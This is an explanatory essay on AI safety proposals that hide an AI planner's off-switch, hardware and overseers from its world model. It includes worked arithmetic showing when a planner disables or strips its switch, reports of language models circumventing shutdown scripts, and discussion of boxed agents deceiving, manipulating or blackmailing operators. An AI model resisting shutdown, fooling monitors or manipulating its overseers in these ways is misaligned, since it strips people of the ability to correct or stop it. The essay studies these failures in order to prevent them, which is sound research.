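# AI planners whose world models leave out their own hardware and overseers

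## Planners, world models and the off-switch

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the results of possible courses of action and picks the one whose results score best. Chess programs, route finders and many robots work this way. A strong planner often finds courses of action that its designers never thought of. That is most of its value, but it is also a worry, because one of those courses might be to stop people from turning the planner off.

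The idea of the off-switch as a safeguard dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" in a radio address. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the address at the start of its argument. A switch only helps if the machine leaves it alone. Some researchers propose to ensure this by leaving the machine, its supervisors and the switch out of the planner's world model, so that the planner never finds a reason to protect the machine or manage its supervisors.

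### A robot sent for coffee

Suppose an office robot's job is to bring a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. Its goal is a rule that scores outcomes, giving one point if the coffee reaches the desk and nothing otherwise. Its world model predicts what an action will lead to in a given state, for example that rolling forward from the doorway will put the robot in the corridor, or that tilting the tray will spill the cup. Its search procedure goes through candidate sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, scores the predicted outcomes by the goal and keeps the best sequence. If outcomes are uncertain, the search weights each outcome's score by that outcome's probability, so this robot chooses the plan most likely to get the coffee to the desk.

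This procedure doesn't distinguish actions that are part of the job from actions that are off limits. The planner judges both taking the lift and wedging the kitchen door open by how they affect the chance of getting coffee. Because it scores plans by their predicted outcomes, preventing an event that the model never predicts doesn't raise a plan's score.

The robot also has a substrate, the hardware and software the planner runs on, which here are a computer, a battery and a program. Its overseers are the people who can watch, correct or stop it, and the systems they use to do so. An off-switch is anything they can use to stop it, such as a red button on the casing or a command over the office network.

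### Why the search finds the switch

Suppose the world model does contain the switch. It includes a colleague who sometimes turns the robot off in the corridor, and it predicts that the robot can't deliver coffee without power. Suppose also that the robot can make a shutdown less likely, for example by locking the corridor door. If locking the door doesn't otherwise interfere with the goal, the plan "lock the door, fetch the coffee" has a higher predicted chance of success than "fetch the coffee", so the planner picks it. Locking the door is an instrumental step, an action that the planner takes only because it helps with a further goal.

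Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a coffee-fetching robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. He made the point more exactly in a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. There he used a Markov decision process, a formal model that lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In his example, the only reward comes from coffee, a human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Pressing that button is then part of the optimal solution, even though the model includes no fear of death or wish for power.

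The general argument goes back at least to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His opening example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his site Self-Aware Systems, he explained that the harmlessness of chess is no protection, because a goal that scores only chess gives no negative weight to murder.

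Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unaltered, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival helps because an agent that still exists later can usually do something for its goal then. More resources can help even with goals that look modest. A planner with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to check repeatedly that there are 32, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and no alternative scores higher.

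Two of Bostrom's remarks bear on the idea of hiding a planner's hardware from it. He noted that software that can copy itself or change bodies need not value any particular piece of hardware, so it has reason to protect hardware only as a means of continuing to pursue its goal. He also held that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise instrumental reasons. If so, a weak planner that ignores its off-switch is poor evidence about how a strong one would behave.

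### How far the argument reaches

This argument is about planners in general, and people who accept the arithmetic still dispute how much follows from it. In the 2019 exchange, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, answered that the robot's reason to survive ends once the coffee arrives, and that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, any more than they would build cars without brakes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in most realistic settings, because people retaliate. In reply to Zador, Russell said his own claim of optimality applied only to the problem as he had defined it. He replied to LeCun that companies already put wrong objectives into powerful systems, citing Facebook's former pursuit of clicks. LeCun's objection doesn't refute the mechanism, but in effect he was predicting that designers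 will counteract it, and one way they might do so is to leave things out of the planner's world model.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even if something would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, or, if they do, that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this to off-switches. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, weighted as the agent weights them. This objection is strong against agents with many values but much weaker against the coffee robot, which has only one.

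In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, optimal behaviour in finite Markov decision processes tends to keep options open, particularly where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. They cautioned that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

The experimental evidence is less conclusive. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who had thirteen language models work through a list of maths problems and told them partway that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and researchers at DeepMind removed the resistance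 in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It is unclear whether these models plan in the sense used here, and the task involved no serious harm. More importantly for what follows, the models knew about the shutdown because the experimenters had told them.

### Keeping the switch in the model

Most researchers working on the problem accept that a capable system will know about its off-switch, and they try to change what it does with that knowledge. They usually call the goal corrigibility. A system is corrigible if it allows people to modify it or turn it off to prevent harm. Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also required that a corrigible system not deceive its programmers, that it tend to repair its safety measures when they break, and that it preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

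Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the clearest alternative to leaving the off-switch and the overseer out of the world model. In their off-switch game, the robot's model includes both, and the robot aims to benefit the human without knowing exactly what that requires. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the human to allow it or turn the robot off. A rational human stops only harmful actions, so waiting never scores worse than the alternatives, and it scores strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of the goal, and poor human judgement can reverse it. For example, a driverless car should not let a toddler switch it off. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that a robot with private information may do best to bypass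 even a perfectly rational human.

This approach needs a planner that understands a lot about itself. Researchers call this situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. That knowledge also makes the off-switch a target. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints explanations by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that scores outcomes by one goal and has a button that would swap in another. When the system reads its own documentation, it learns what the button does, and by its current goal the future goes better if nobody presses it. Proposals to omit the switch from the planner's world model are meant to keep the system from learning this.

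### Agents outside and inside their world

Most of the theory of rational action describes a planner that does not represent itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pictures, and he can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world and smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so events in the world can alter her, and she can alter herself.

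Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring reward, treats its agent like Alexei. The agent acts on the environment and receives observations and rewards from it, but the agent's own workings are not part of that environment. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a perfectly rational agent. A coffee robot designed this way would model corridors and cups but not the processor that runs the model.

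Demski and Garrabrant treat the agent's absence from its own world model as a gap in the theory, and they show why it is hard to fill. In their example, an agent that can predict its own behaviour chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, then taking the ten has probability zero, and the usual calculation of that option's expected value requires dividing by zero. An agent outside the world it models avoids this problem because it does not predict its own choice. Theorists therefore first left the agent out for convenience, long before anyone proposed doing so as a safety measure.

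Leaving the agent's computation out of a world model does not by itself hide the off-switch, however. Russell's coffee problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, with the agent outside the world as Alexei is, and the agent still has reason to disable the human. Turner and colleagues proved their result in the same kind of model. Both models omit the agent's computation but include a state in which the agent is off and receives no further reward.

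### The proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal is to deliberately build or train a world model that omits the planner's hardware, overseers and off-switch, or in which they make no difference to the planner's predicted success. The goal stays the same, and the search can be arbitrarily powerful. Every plan it finds works through things the model represents. Since the model never predicts that someone will stop the planner, no plan scores higher by preventing a shutdown.

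Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, replies to Omohundro. The post argues that a chess program searches a space of chess positions and its goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power will never lead it to attack its opponent. It grants that a program whose search covers more than chess would find the tactics Omohundro fears, as would a military drone that had been taught to play chess. The disagreement is partly about different machines, since Omohundro describes a robot whose model includes its plug and the post describes a program that models only chess. But Omohundro also claimed that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to model their own operation, and if he is right, the program's model may not stay limited to chess.

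Chess is an easy case because nothing about the computer or its owner affects which move is good. The coffee robot has to steer around people in the corridor and take orders from them, and some of them are its overseers. It also has to get back before its battery runs out. So one question is whether a world model has to include the planner's hardware and overseers to be useful outside a game.

The omission also may not last. A robot that learns from experience will collect records of trips that ended halfway for reasons its model can't explain, and training that rewards better prediction pushes the model towards an explanation.

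A planner whose model leaves out its off-switch has no reason to attack the switch, but it also has no reason to spare or repair it. That alone falls short of what Soares and colleagues asked for. A robot with such a planner may park its trolley in front of the emergency stop every morning, because that stretch of wall is empty in its model.

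## What leaving something out of the model means, with a worked example

A designer can hide an off-switch from a planner in more than one way. One planner's model may have no way to represent the switch. Another's may include the switch, its cable and the operator's finger, but not the fact that pressing the switch stops the planner. These designs have different weaknesses, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of omission.

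- Absent: the model has no variable for the thing. The computer is absent in this sense from a chess program's model.
- Cut off: the model has a variable for the thing, but the thing no longer affects the planner. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes a planner whose model contains its stop button but predicts that the planner can carry on after someone presses it.
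- Unmarked: the thing is in the model, but nothing identifies it as the planner's own. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a blog post, imagines a system whose model includes news of an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but not the fact that the project is the system itself.
- Unconsulted: the system has the knowledge, but this search does not use it. Holtman notes that a second learning program could use a planner's records to predict the planner's own behaviour, and he never uses such predictions to build the model in which the planner searches.

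The objections to leaving things out don't apply equally to these four. If a useful robot has to represent the people around it, its model can't omit its operators, but it can still cut them off, because a model that does so still shows them walking the corridor and giving orders. Continued learning mostly threatens models in which the switch is absent or unmarked, because the system could work out the missing fact from its records. A planner whose switch is cut off already has the facts, and its safety depends on the cut staying in place.

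If a program holds knowledge that its planner isn't supposed to use, safety depends on keeping the part that holds the knowledge separate from the part that plans. A similar separation is needed when the world model doesn't identify which machine the planner runs on. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* mentions one way this separation could fail. A race condition, which is a bug that makes a program's result depend on the timing of its hardware, could carry information about the physical machine into the world model.

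### Ten steps and a switch

Suppose a machine earns 1 unit for every step it works in a 10-step job. With probability 0.3, its operators switch it off after step 3, and it earns nothing more. The machine can also spend step 1 disabling the switch, which earns it nothing in that step but prevents a shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown similarly, as a set of states that an agent cannot leave once it enters them.

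Suppose first that the planner's model contains all of this. If the machine just works, it is sure of 3 units from the first three steps and has a 0.7 chance of the other 7, so the plan scores 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9. If it disables the switch, it earns nothing in step 1 and 1 unit in each of the other nine, so the plan scores 9. The second score is higher, so the planner disables the switch.

Let p be the probability of a shutdown. Working scores an average of 3 + 7(1 − p), or 10 − 7p, while disabling the switch scores 9 whatever p is. The two are equal when p is 1/7, or about 14%. The planner disables the switch only if a shutdown is more likely than that, because otherwise disabling it isn't worth a step.

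The 1 in that fraction is what the planner loses by disabling the switch, and the 7 is what it would lose in a shutdown, so the threshold falls as the job gets longer. In a 100-step job with the same switch, the planner would lose 97 units in a shutdown, so a shutdown probability just above 1% is enough to make disabling the switch the better plan. If the planner lost nothing by disabling the switch, any chance of shutdown would be enough, as in Russell's coffee example.

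### The same machine with the switch absent

If the switch is removed from the model but nothing changes in the factory, the model no longer predicts a shutdown, so working scores 10. The planner can still consider the movements that would disable the switch, such as opening a panel and pulling a plug, but the model predicts only that they waste a step, so that plan scores 9 and the planner chooses to work. If the operators press the button after step 3, the machine stops, because the real switch is intact. So far, the omission does what its supporters want.

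That changes with a third plan, which is to strip the switch's cable for copper that the machine can use. Stripping it takes no time away from the job, so this plan is worth 11 units. The model represents the cable only as copper in a wall, so the planner picks this plan over the ones worth 10 and 9, and the operators' button no longer works. The planner gets no sign of a problem, because it predicted 11 units and, with a shutdown now impossible, it produces 11.

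Holtman describes the same failure in one of his own designs, where people use an input terminal to correct the planner's goal. The planner gains nothing by influencing the signal from the terminal, but the terminal is also a physical object that the planner might take apart for spare parts or scrap metal.

A planner with the full model also strips the cable, since 11 beats both 9 and 7.9, so the omission isn't to blame. The full-model planner has more reason to strip it, because doing so gains 3.1 units over simply working, 1 from the copper and 2.1 from no longer risking a shutdown. Leaving out the switch removes the 2.1-unit motive but doesn't protect the cable, because the 1 unit from the copper remains.

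In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily do harm there, and stable if undirected action is unlikely to. A puzzle box is both, because it opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Removing a planner's incentive to interfere makes it safe only around stable things, and a switch whose cable is worth stripping is not stable. In their simulated recommender system, users' tastes drifted even when the program chose articles at random, and they concluded that removing the incentive was "not enough to ensure safety".

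### Adding a penalty

If the model leaves out the switch, nobody can add the obvious repair, a 5-unit penalty for touching it, because no variable represents the switch or whether it has been touched.

Economists draw a related distinction between thinking something impossible and having no conception of it. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, gives a test based only on choices. Someone who is certain an event won't happen doesn't respond to payments made if it happens, but still responds to payments made if it doesn't. Someone unaware of the event responds to neither. Similarly, a planner without the switch in its model would not respond to a fine for breaking the switch or a bonus for keeping it intact.

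The designers could partly get around this by penalizing the planner for taking copper from that particular wall, since the model does contain copper. That would stop the stripping plan, but only because the designers had foreseen it. They would need another rule for a plan that used the panel as a shelf bracket, and in effect they would be putting the switch back into the model piece by piece.

With the switch cut off, the rule is easy to write because the model still contains the button, the panel and the cable. The model predicts that the machine keeps working whatever happens to them. Without a fine, working scores 10, disabling the switch scores 9 and stripping the cable scores 11, the same as when the switch is absent, so the planner strips the cable. With the fine, stripping drops to 6 and disabling to 4, so the planner chooses working, which still scores 10.

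| Planner's model | Work | Disable the switch | Strip the cable | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.9 | 9 | 11 | Strip |
| Full, with a fine of 5 | 7.9 | 4 | 6 | Work |
| Switch absent | 10 | 9 | 11 | Strip |
| Switch cut off | 10 | 9 | 11 | Strip |
| Switch cut off, with a fine of 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Work |

The second row shows that the fine also works in the full model, but it is no longer enough when the job lasts 100 steps. In the full model, working then scores 3 + 0.7 × 97 = 70.9, while stripping the cable scores 101, or 96 after the fine, so the planner strips the cable. With the switch cut out of the model, working scores 100, so the planner works instead.

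In the full model, the fine has to exceed the value of the copper plus the planner's expected loss from a shutdown, a total of 30.1 units here. With the cut, it only has to exceed the copper's value of 1 unit, regardless of the job's length or the chance of a shutdown. This is an advantage because the designers may not know how much a capable planner would stand to lose.

Suppose the model contains "the machine in hall 4" and its switch, but not the fact that this machine carries out the planner's plans. Whether the planner has a reason to disable the switch then depends on its goal. If the goal counts only the units that the plan produces directly, the scores are 10, 9 and 11 again. If it counts every unit made in the factory, the planner also counts 7.9 expected units from the machine in hall 4, and it can raise that to 10 by spending a step on disabling the switch. Disabling the switch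 then scores 19, compared with 17.9 for leaving it alone, the same margin of 1.1 as in the full model. The planner would disable its own switch to help what its model treats as another machine. So a planner with no concept of itself can still have a motive to protect its hardware, as it would for any equipment that serves its goal.

Holtman proposes solving the scrap-metal problem without a fine, by putting the terminal far from the planner's factory and keeping a steady supply of metal and spare parts closer by. In the example, if loose copper lies next to the machine and stripping the cable takes just half a step, the loose copper gives 11 and the cable 10.5. This also protects a switch that the model leaves out, as long as the designers have guessed what the planner might want the cable for.

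### The list and the forecast

The scores in the table hold only if the designers have correctly listed what counts as touching the switch. If the list names the button and the panel but not the cable, stripping scores 11 and the planner chooses it. Holtman suggests a penalty for any object that enters a zone around the protected hardware, with sensors like those in a burglar alarm to detect it. The designers would then specify a region of space instead of a list of parts. He also concedes that a highly intelligent planner might find an easy way to fool the sensors, one their designers overlooked.

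If the model predicts that the sensors catch the stripping with probability q, the stripping plan scores 11 − 5q, which is below 10 only if q is more than 1/5. With a fine of 50, q would only have to be more than 1/50. But Holtman points out that large fines give the planner a reason to build defences around the zones, which could endanger bystanders.

Small mistakes in how the model describes shutdown can matter as much as leaving something out. Gunter and colleagues prove that, for nearly optimal agents, a small change in the environment doesn't turn an agent that shuts down into one that avoids shutdown, provided that the change doesn't let the agent "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. When such a state exists, an arbitrarily small change can turn an agent that shuts down into one that never does.

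The planner with the cut-off switch also overestimates its output, expecting 10 units from working when the true expectation is 7.9. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this kind of design effective disbelief. The agent acts as if some event could never happen, and would bet against it at any odds. In the factory, suppose a hurried schedule earns 6 units in the first three steps and 3 in the other seven. Its true expected value is 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1, slightly better than the 7.9 from steady work. But the planner scores it at 9 against 10 and turns it down, because its model contains no reason to finish early.

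Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with accurate beliefs behaves the same way if it receives a fixed reward whenever the event happens. This does not make the machine safe without the false forecast, because the proof requires that the agent cannot influence the event, and the machine can influence its own shutdown. If the fixed total for being switched off is 0, working scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the planner goes back to disabling the switch, which scores 9. If the total is 20, the planner would do best by getting itself switched off.

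Cutting a different link can repair the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues use a result by Everitt and others that a planner can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Holtman's stop-button design cuts the path after the switch, so pressing the button has no effect on the reward the planner can get. Farquhar and colleagues cut it before the switch, scoring each plan as if it had no effect on the state of the delicate thing. In the machine example, every plan then faces a working switch and the same 0.3 chance of a shutdown. Working scores 7.9, which is accurate. Disabling the switch scores 2 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.9, because in this forecast it wastes a step and changes nothing else. Stripping the cable scores 8.9, so the fine is still needed to bring that plan down to 3.9.

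In a small test of this method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. When the scoring holds the person's position fixed, the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent sees this and takes the short path. Likewise, if the machine's switch had already broken on its own, the machine would adjust and correctly expect 10 units from working.

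## Confining the model to a single domain

The factory machine had an off-switch within reach, so its designers had to choose how to hide it. A planner whose domain contains no switches, such as a chess program, avoids this problem. Some researchers want the same protection for more useful work. Suppose a planner designs drugs. Its world model predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a target protein. The planner searches over molecular structures and outputs a formula. The world model contains no computers, laboratories or people, so no formula can score higher by keeping the planner running.

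A planner that models only chemistry can still cause harm when a chemist makes the molecule it designed and a patient swallows it. The planner had no reason to choose a poison, but it also had no reason to avoid one, because its model doesn't include patients. Proposals for confining a planner differ in where they set the limits of the domain, but each has to address what happens when people use the planner's answer outside those limits.

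### Proofs that hold inside a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model written as mathematics, a safety specification that sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Its co-authors include Russell and Omohundro, who both argued that goal-seeking machines would resist shutdown. Dalrymple's employer, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

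A verifier needs a world model to prove things about results, such as that a tank never overflows. Without one, it can only prove things about inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never opens a valve more than halfway. Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world and so needs no model. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1, and a set of causal models that experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, because they know or control the conditions in which these systems operate.

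The world model can leave out whatever the specification doesn't depend on. For a tank controller, that probably includes the control room and the computer the controller runs on. But the model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, so if the specification forbids interfering with the off-switch, the model has to include the off-switch.

This also differs from the chess program because the model belongs to the verifier, not to the AI that proposes the plans. That AI can be any system, including one that nobody understands and that knows all about its own hardware. People are relying on the verifier's check, which can't account for anything outside its model. If the verifier's model of the factory lists the switch's cable as ordinary copper, the plan that strips the cable passes.

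Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will need to include people, and they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They propose listing the things a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose the coffee robot moves at 1 metre per second and travels 25 centimetres in the half second it takes to brake to a stop. If the model lets people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, a person can cover another metre in that time. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres will therefore have stopped by the time they touch, whatever the person was trying to do.

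It would be a mistake to score the planner's own job this way. In the factory, working was worth 7.9 units and disabling the switch was worth 9. If the model listed a shutdown by the operators after step 3 as possible but gave it no probability, a planner that went by the worst case would score working at 3, and disabling the switch would beat it by 6 units instead of 1.1. A safety rule like "never move while touching someone" doesn't cause this problem, because a robot that is switched off satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by pushing further.

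One reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough is that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proven to meet its specification in the model over 100 steps has at least a 90% chance of meeting it in reality. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37%, so long plans need much better models than short ones.

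They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but such a model could be a tangle inside the AI that no expert can audit, and the proposal needs an audit. Finally, they reply that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. I find this convincing for tanks and aircraft, where the list of assumptions is short enough to check.

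### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a sealed room as the boundary. Their planner, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the remaining steps pass at once with zero reward before the door unlocks.

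The planner chooses what to print to maximize its reward in the current episode, ignoring later episodes. Its model can include the outside world, which an advanced system would infer from inside the room anyway. But the operator can't do anything outside until the episode is over and its rewards are complete, so the planner gains no reward by persuading the operator to act there. The outside world is cut off in the same sense as Holtman's stop button, but by physical walls.

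The room must be well isolated from the outside world. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, another vacuum and a second concrete box, all inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the concrete, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than coal mining, and they think a nation or a large company could afford it.

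Physically confining the planner doesn't determine what it believes, however. It has to learn its world model from experience, and it could learn either that the reward is the number the operator types or that it is the number in the computer's memory. Both models fit the planner's records equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But someone could alter the memory after the episode, so a planner with the second model has a reason to trick the operator into arranging the alteration.

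Cohen and colleagues break the tie by penalizing memory use. Each candidate model is a program with a limited number of memory cells for predicting events during an episode and unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes. The planner's initial confidence in a model is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every cell in the limited part. A model of the honest arrangement can leave outside events uncomputed until the episode ends, because nothing there affects the reward. A model in which tampering increases the reward has to compute some outside events before it can output the reward, which should take more cells. If β is one half and the tampering model uses 20 more cells, then other things being equal it starts out about a million times less likely.

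Their main theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability that the planner eventually uses only "benign" models approaches 1. In a benign model, the rewards of an episode never depend on outside events that the planner's actions in that episode caused. They also prove that the planner eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes to show it what to do, and does so less often as the planner has less to learn.

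These results depend on strong assumptions. The planner must start with some confidence in the true model of the world, so it has to consider programs large enough to simulate the whole world. Nobody could actually run BoMAI for this reason. The results also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.

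Cohen and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence for this last assumption, from a public leaderboard of agents trained on simple simulated tasks. Good agents for larger environments generally used wider neural networks, from 20 units for a task with 2 state variables to 1,600 for a task with 24. But another task with 24 variables took only 400 units, so something other than size also matters. The theorem also requires that modeling a room together with the world around it take extra memory, which the comparison doesn't test.

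The theorem also doesn't establish when the planner will settle on benign models. For the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the planner will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still relies on this argument for the early period.

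The sealed room cuts the planner off from the outside world but not from its operator. A planner that learns to predict its rewards will learn what pleases the operator, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers. It has an incentive to give correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues reply that this failure isn't dangerous, so people can experiment until they fix it. For example, the operators could spend an episode asking for the best case against the last proposal, which would make them better judges of the next one. This reply is reasonable for a faulty proof but less so for a faulty drug, which could hurt people before anyone noticed the fault.

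Cohen and colleagues take the risk of blackmail more seriously. The planner could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. But it can only affect the outside world through the operator. If the operator leaves the room and does nothing, the planner can't carry out the threat, so they doubt that it could make a credible one.

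### Science without models of people

BoMAI's remaining problems come from its knowledge of its operator. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems without such knowledge. They use "human models" to mean both models of people's values, learned from what people say, do or approve of, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking. Much safety research depends on these models because human values are hard to write down and having a system learn them seems easier. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted work on systems without human models to proceed alongside this research.

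A planner of this kind would model physics, chemistry and mathematics, search over proofs, materials or machine parts, and produce a design. A system that has learned very little about people is a long way from being able to manipulate them. People can also check its work more independently. For example, engineers' approval of a bridge design is better evidence that the bridge is good if the planner doesn't know what engineers like, because a planner that models them may partly suit the design to their tastes.

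The drawback is that most jobs worth doing involve people's wishes. The more exactly the designers describe the bridge they want, the more they tell the planner about themselves. Similarly, if supervisors comment on the planner's reasoning and training adjusts it accordingly, the planner can learn what they look for. Keeping people out of the model therefore means giving up some supervision that might have caught a mistake, and it isn't obvious that this is worthwhile.

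Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, included a version of the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He called it STEM AI, because the system would work only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger asks whether each proposal is a competitive way to produce advanced AI, and whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. STEM AI does worse on the second question, because it might design a better battery but couldn't run a company or negotiate a contract. A supporter could answer that a few technical results might be valuable enough to justify a system that can do nothing else. That seems plausible for batteries and medicines, but it wouldn't stop others from building more general systems.

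The model may also learn about people by accident. Journal articles that teach a planner chemistry also show how chemists argue, which claims they doubt and how they report failed experiments. Training the planner only on measurements and equations would avoid most of this but would also leave out much of what chemists know.

### One domain at a time

A planner could instead know about its operators but ignore them while it works on something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "domaining". He included it in a list of corrigibility principles for a piece of collaborative fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he explained that the principles are for a "Bounded Thing", a system that carries out one task or type of task without destroying the world.

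The list, reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, says that the system should only work out what it needs to know for its task, and should do most of its searching inside one domain. It shouldn't reason about its operators while working out how to build a tool for handling molecules. Yudkowsky's reason is that "Cross-domain reasoning is where a lot of the threats come from."

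A related principle, which he calls behaviorism, is that the system shouldn't model other minds in accurate detail. His example is a planner that starts to suspect it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will punish it unless it designs its solution to influence its operators in a certain way. A planner that reasons about the aliens' motives might comply, but one that never models minds wouldn't consider the threat. The same reasoning applies to any person or system that could threaten a planner.

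Yudkowsky also wants designers to list what a search may use instead of what it may not. The factory's designers might leave the cable off a list of forbidden parts, but a search limited to listed reactions and materials still couldn't use it. If the designers forget to list a material the planner needs, the planner becomes less useful, which is a better mistake to make.

None of this explains how to keep the system's information about its operators away from a capable search that would benefit from it. Yudkowsky also refers only to "most" searches. Somebody or something has to split a large task into chemistry, engineering and purchasing and then combine the results, and that part of the system handles several domains at once.

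Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that he didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of features, and preferred to ask what makes a system corrigible. In his example, a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase gets a fairly good rating for admitting it and a bad one for a clumsy cover-up. But buying an identical vase and lying about it successfully gets the best rating, because the owner never finds out. Domaining would help here, since a cleaner can hardly plan a successful lie without predicting what the owner will notice. It wouldn't help if training had already rewarded the habit of quietly replacing broken things.

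Yudkowsky endorses domaining only in a limited way. It is one of more than a dozen principles, and the experts in the story don't think it wise to build the system even as a precaution. They work out the theory in case someone has to build it in a hurry. Still, he is hard to please about safety proposals, and he thinks this one is worth having.

### Growing up in another world

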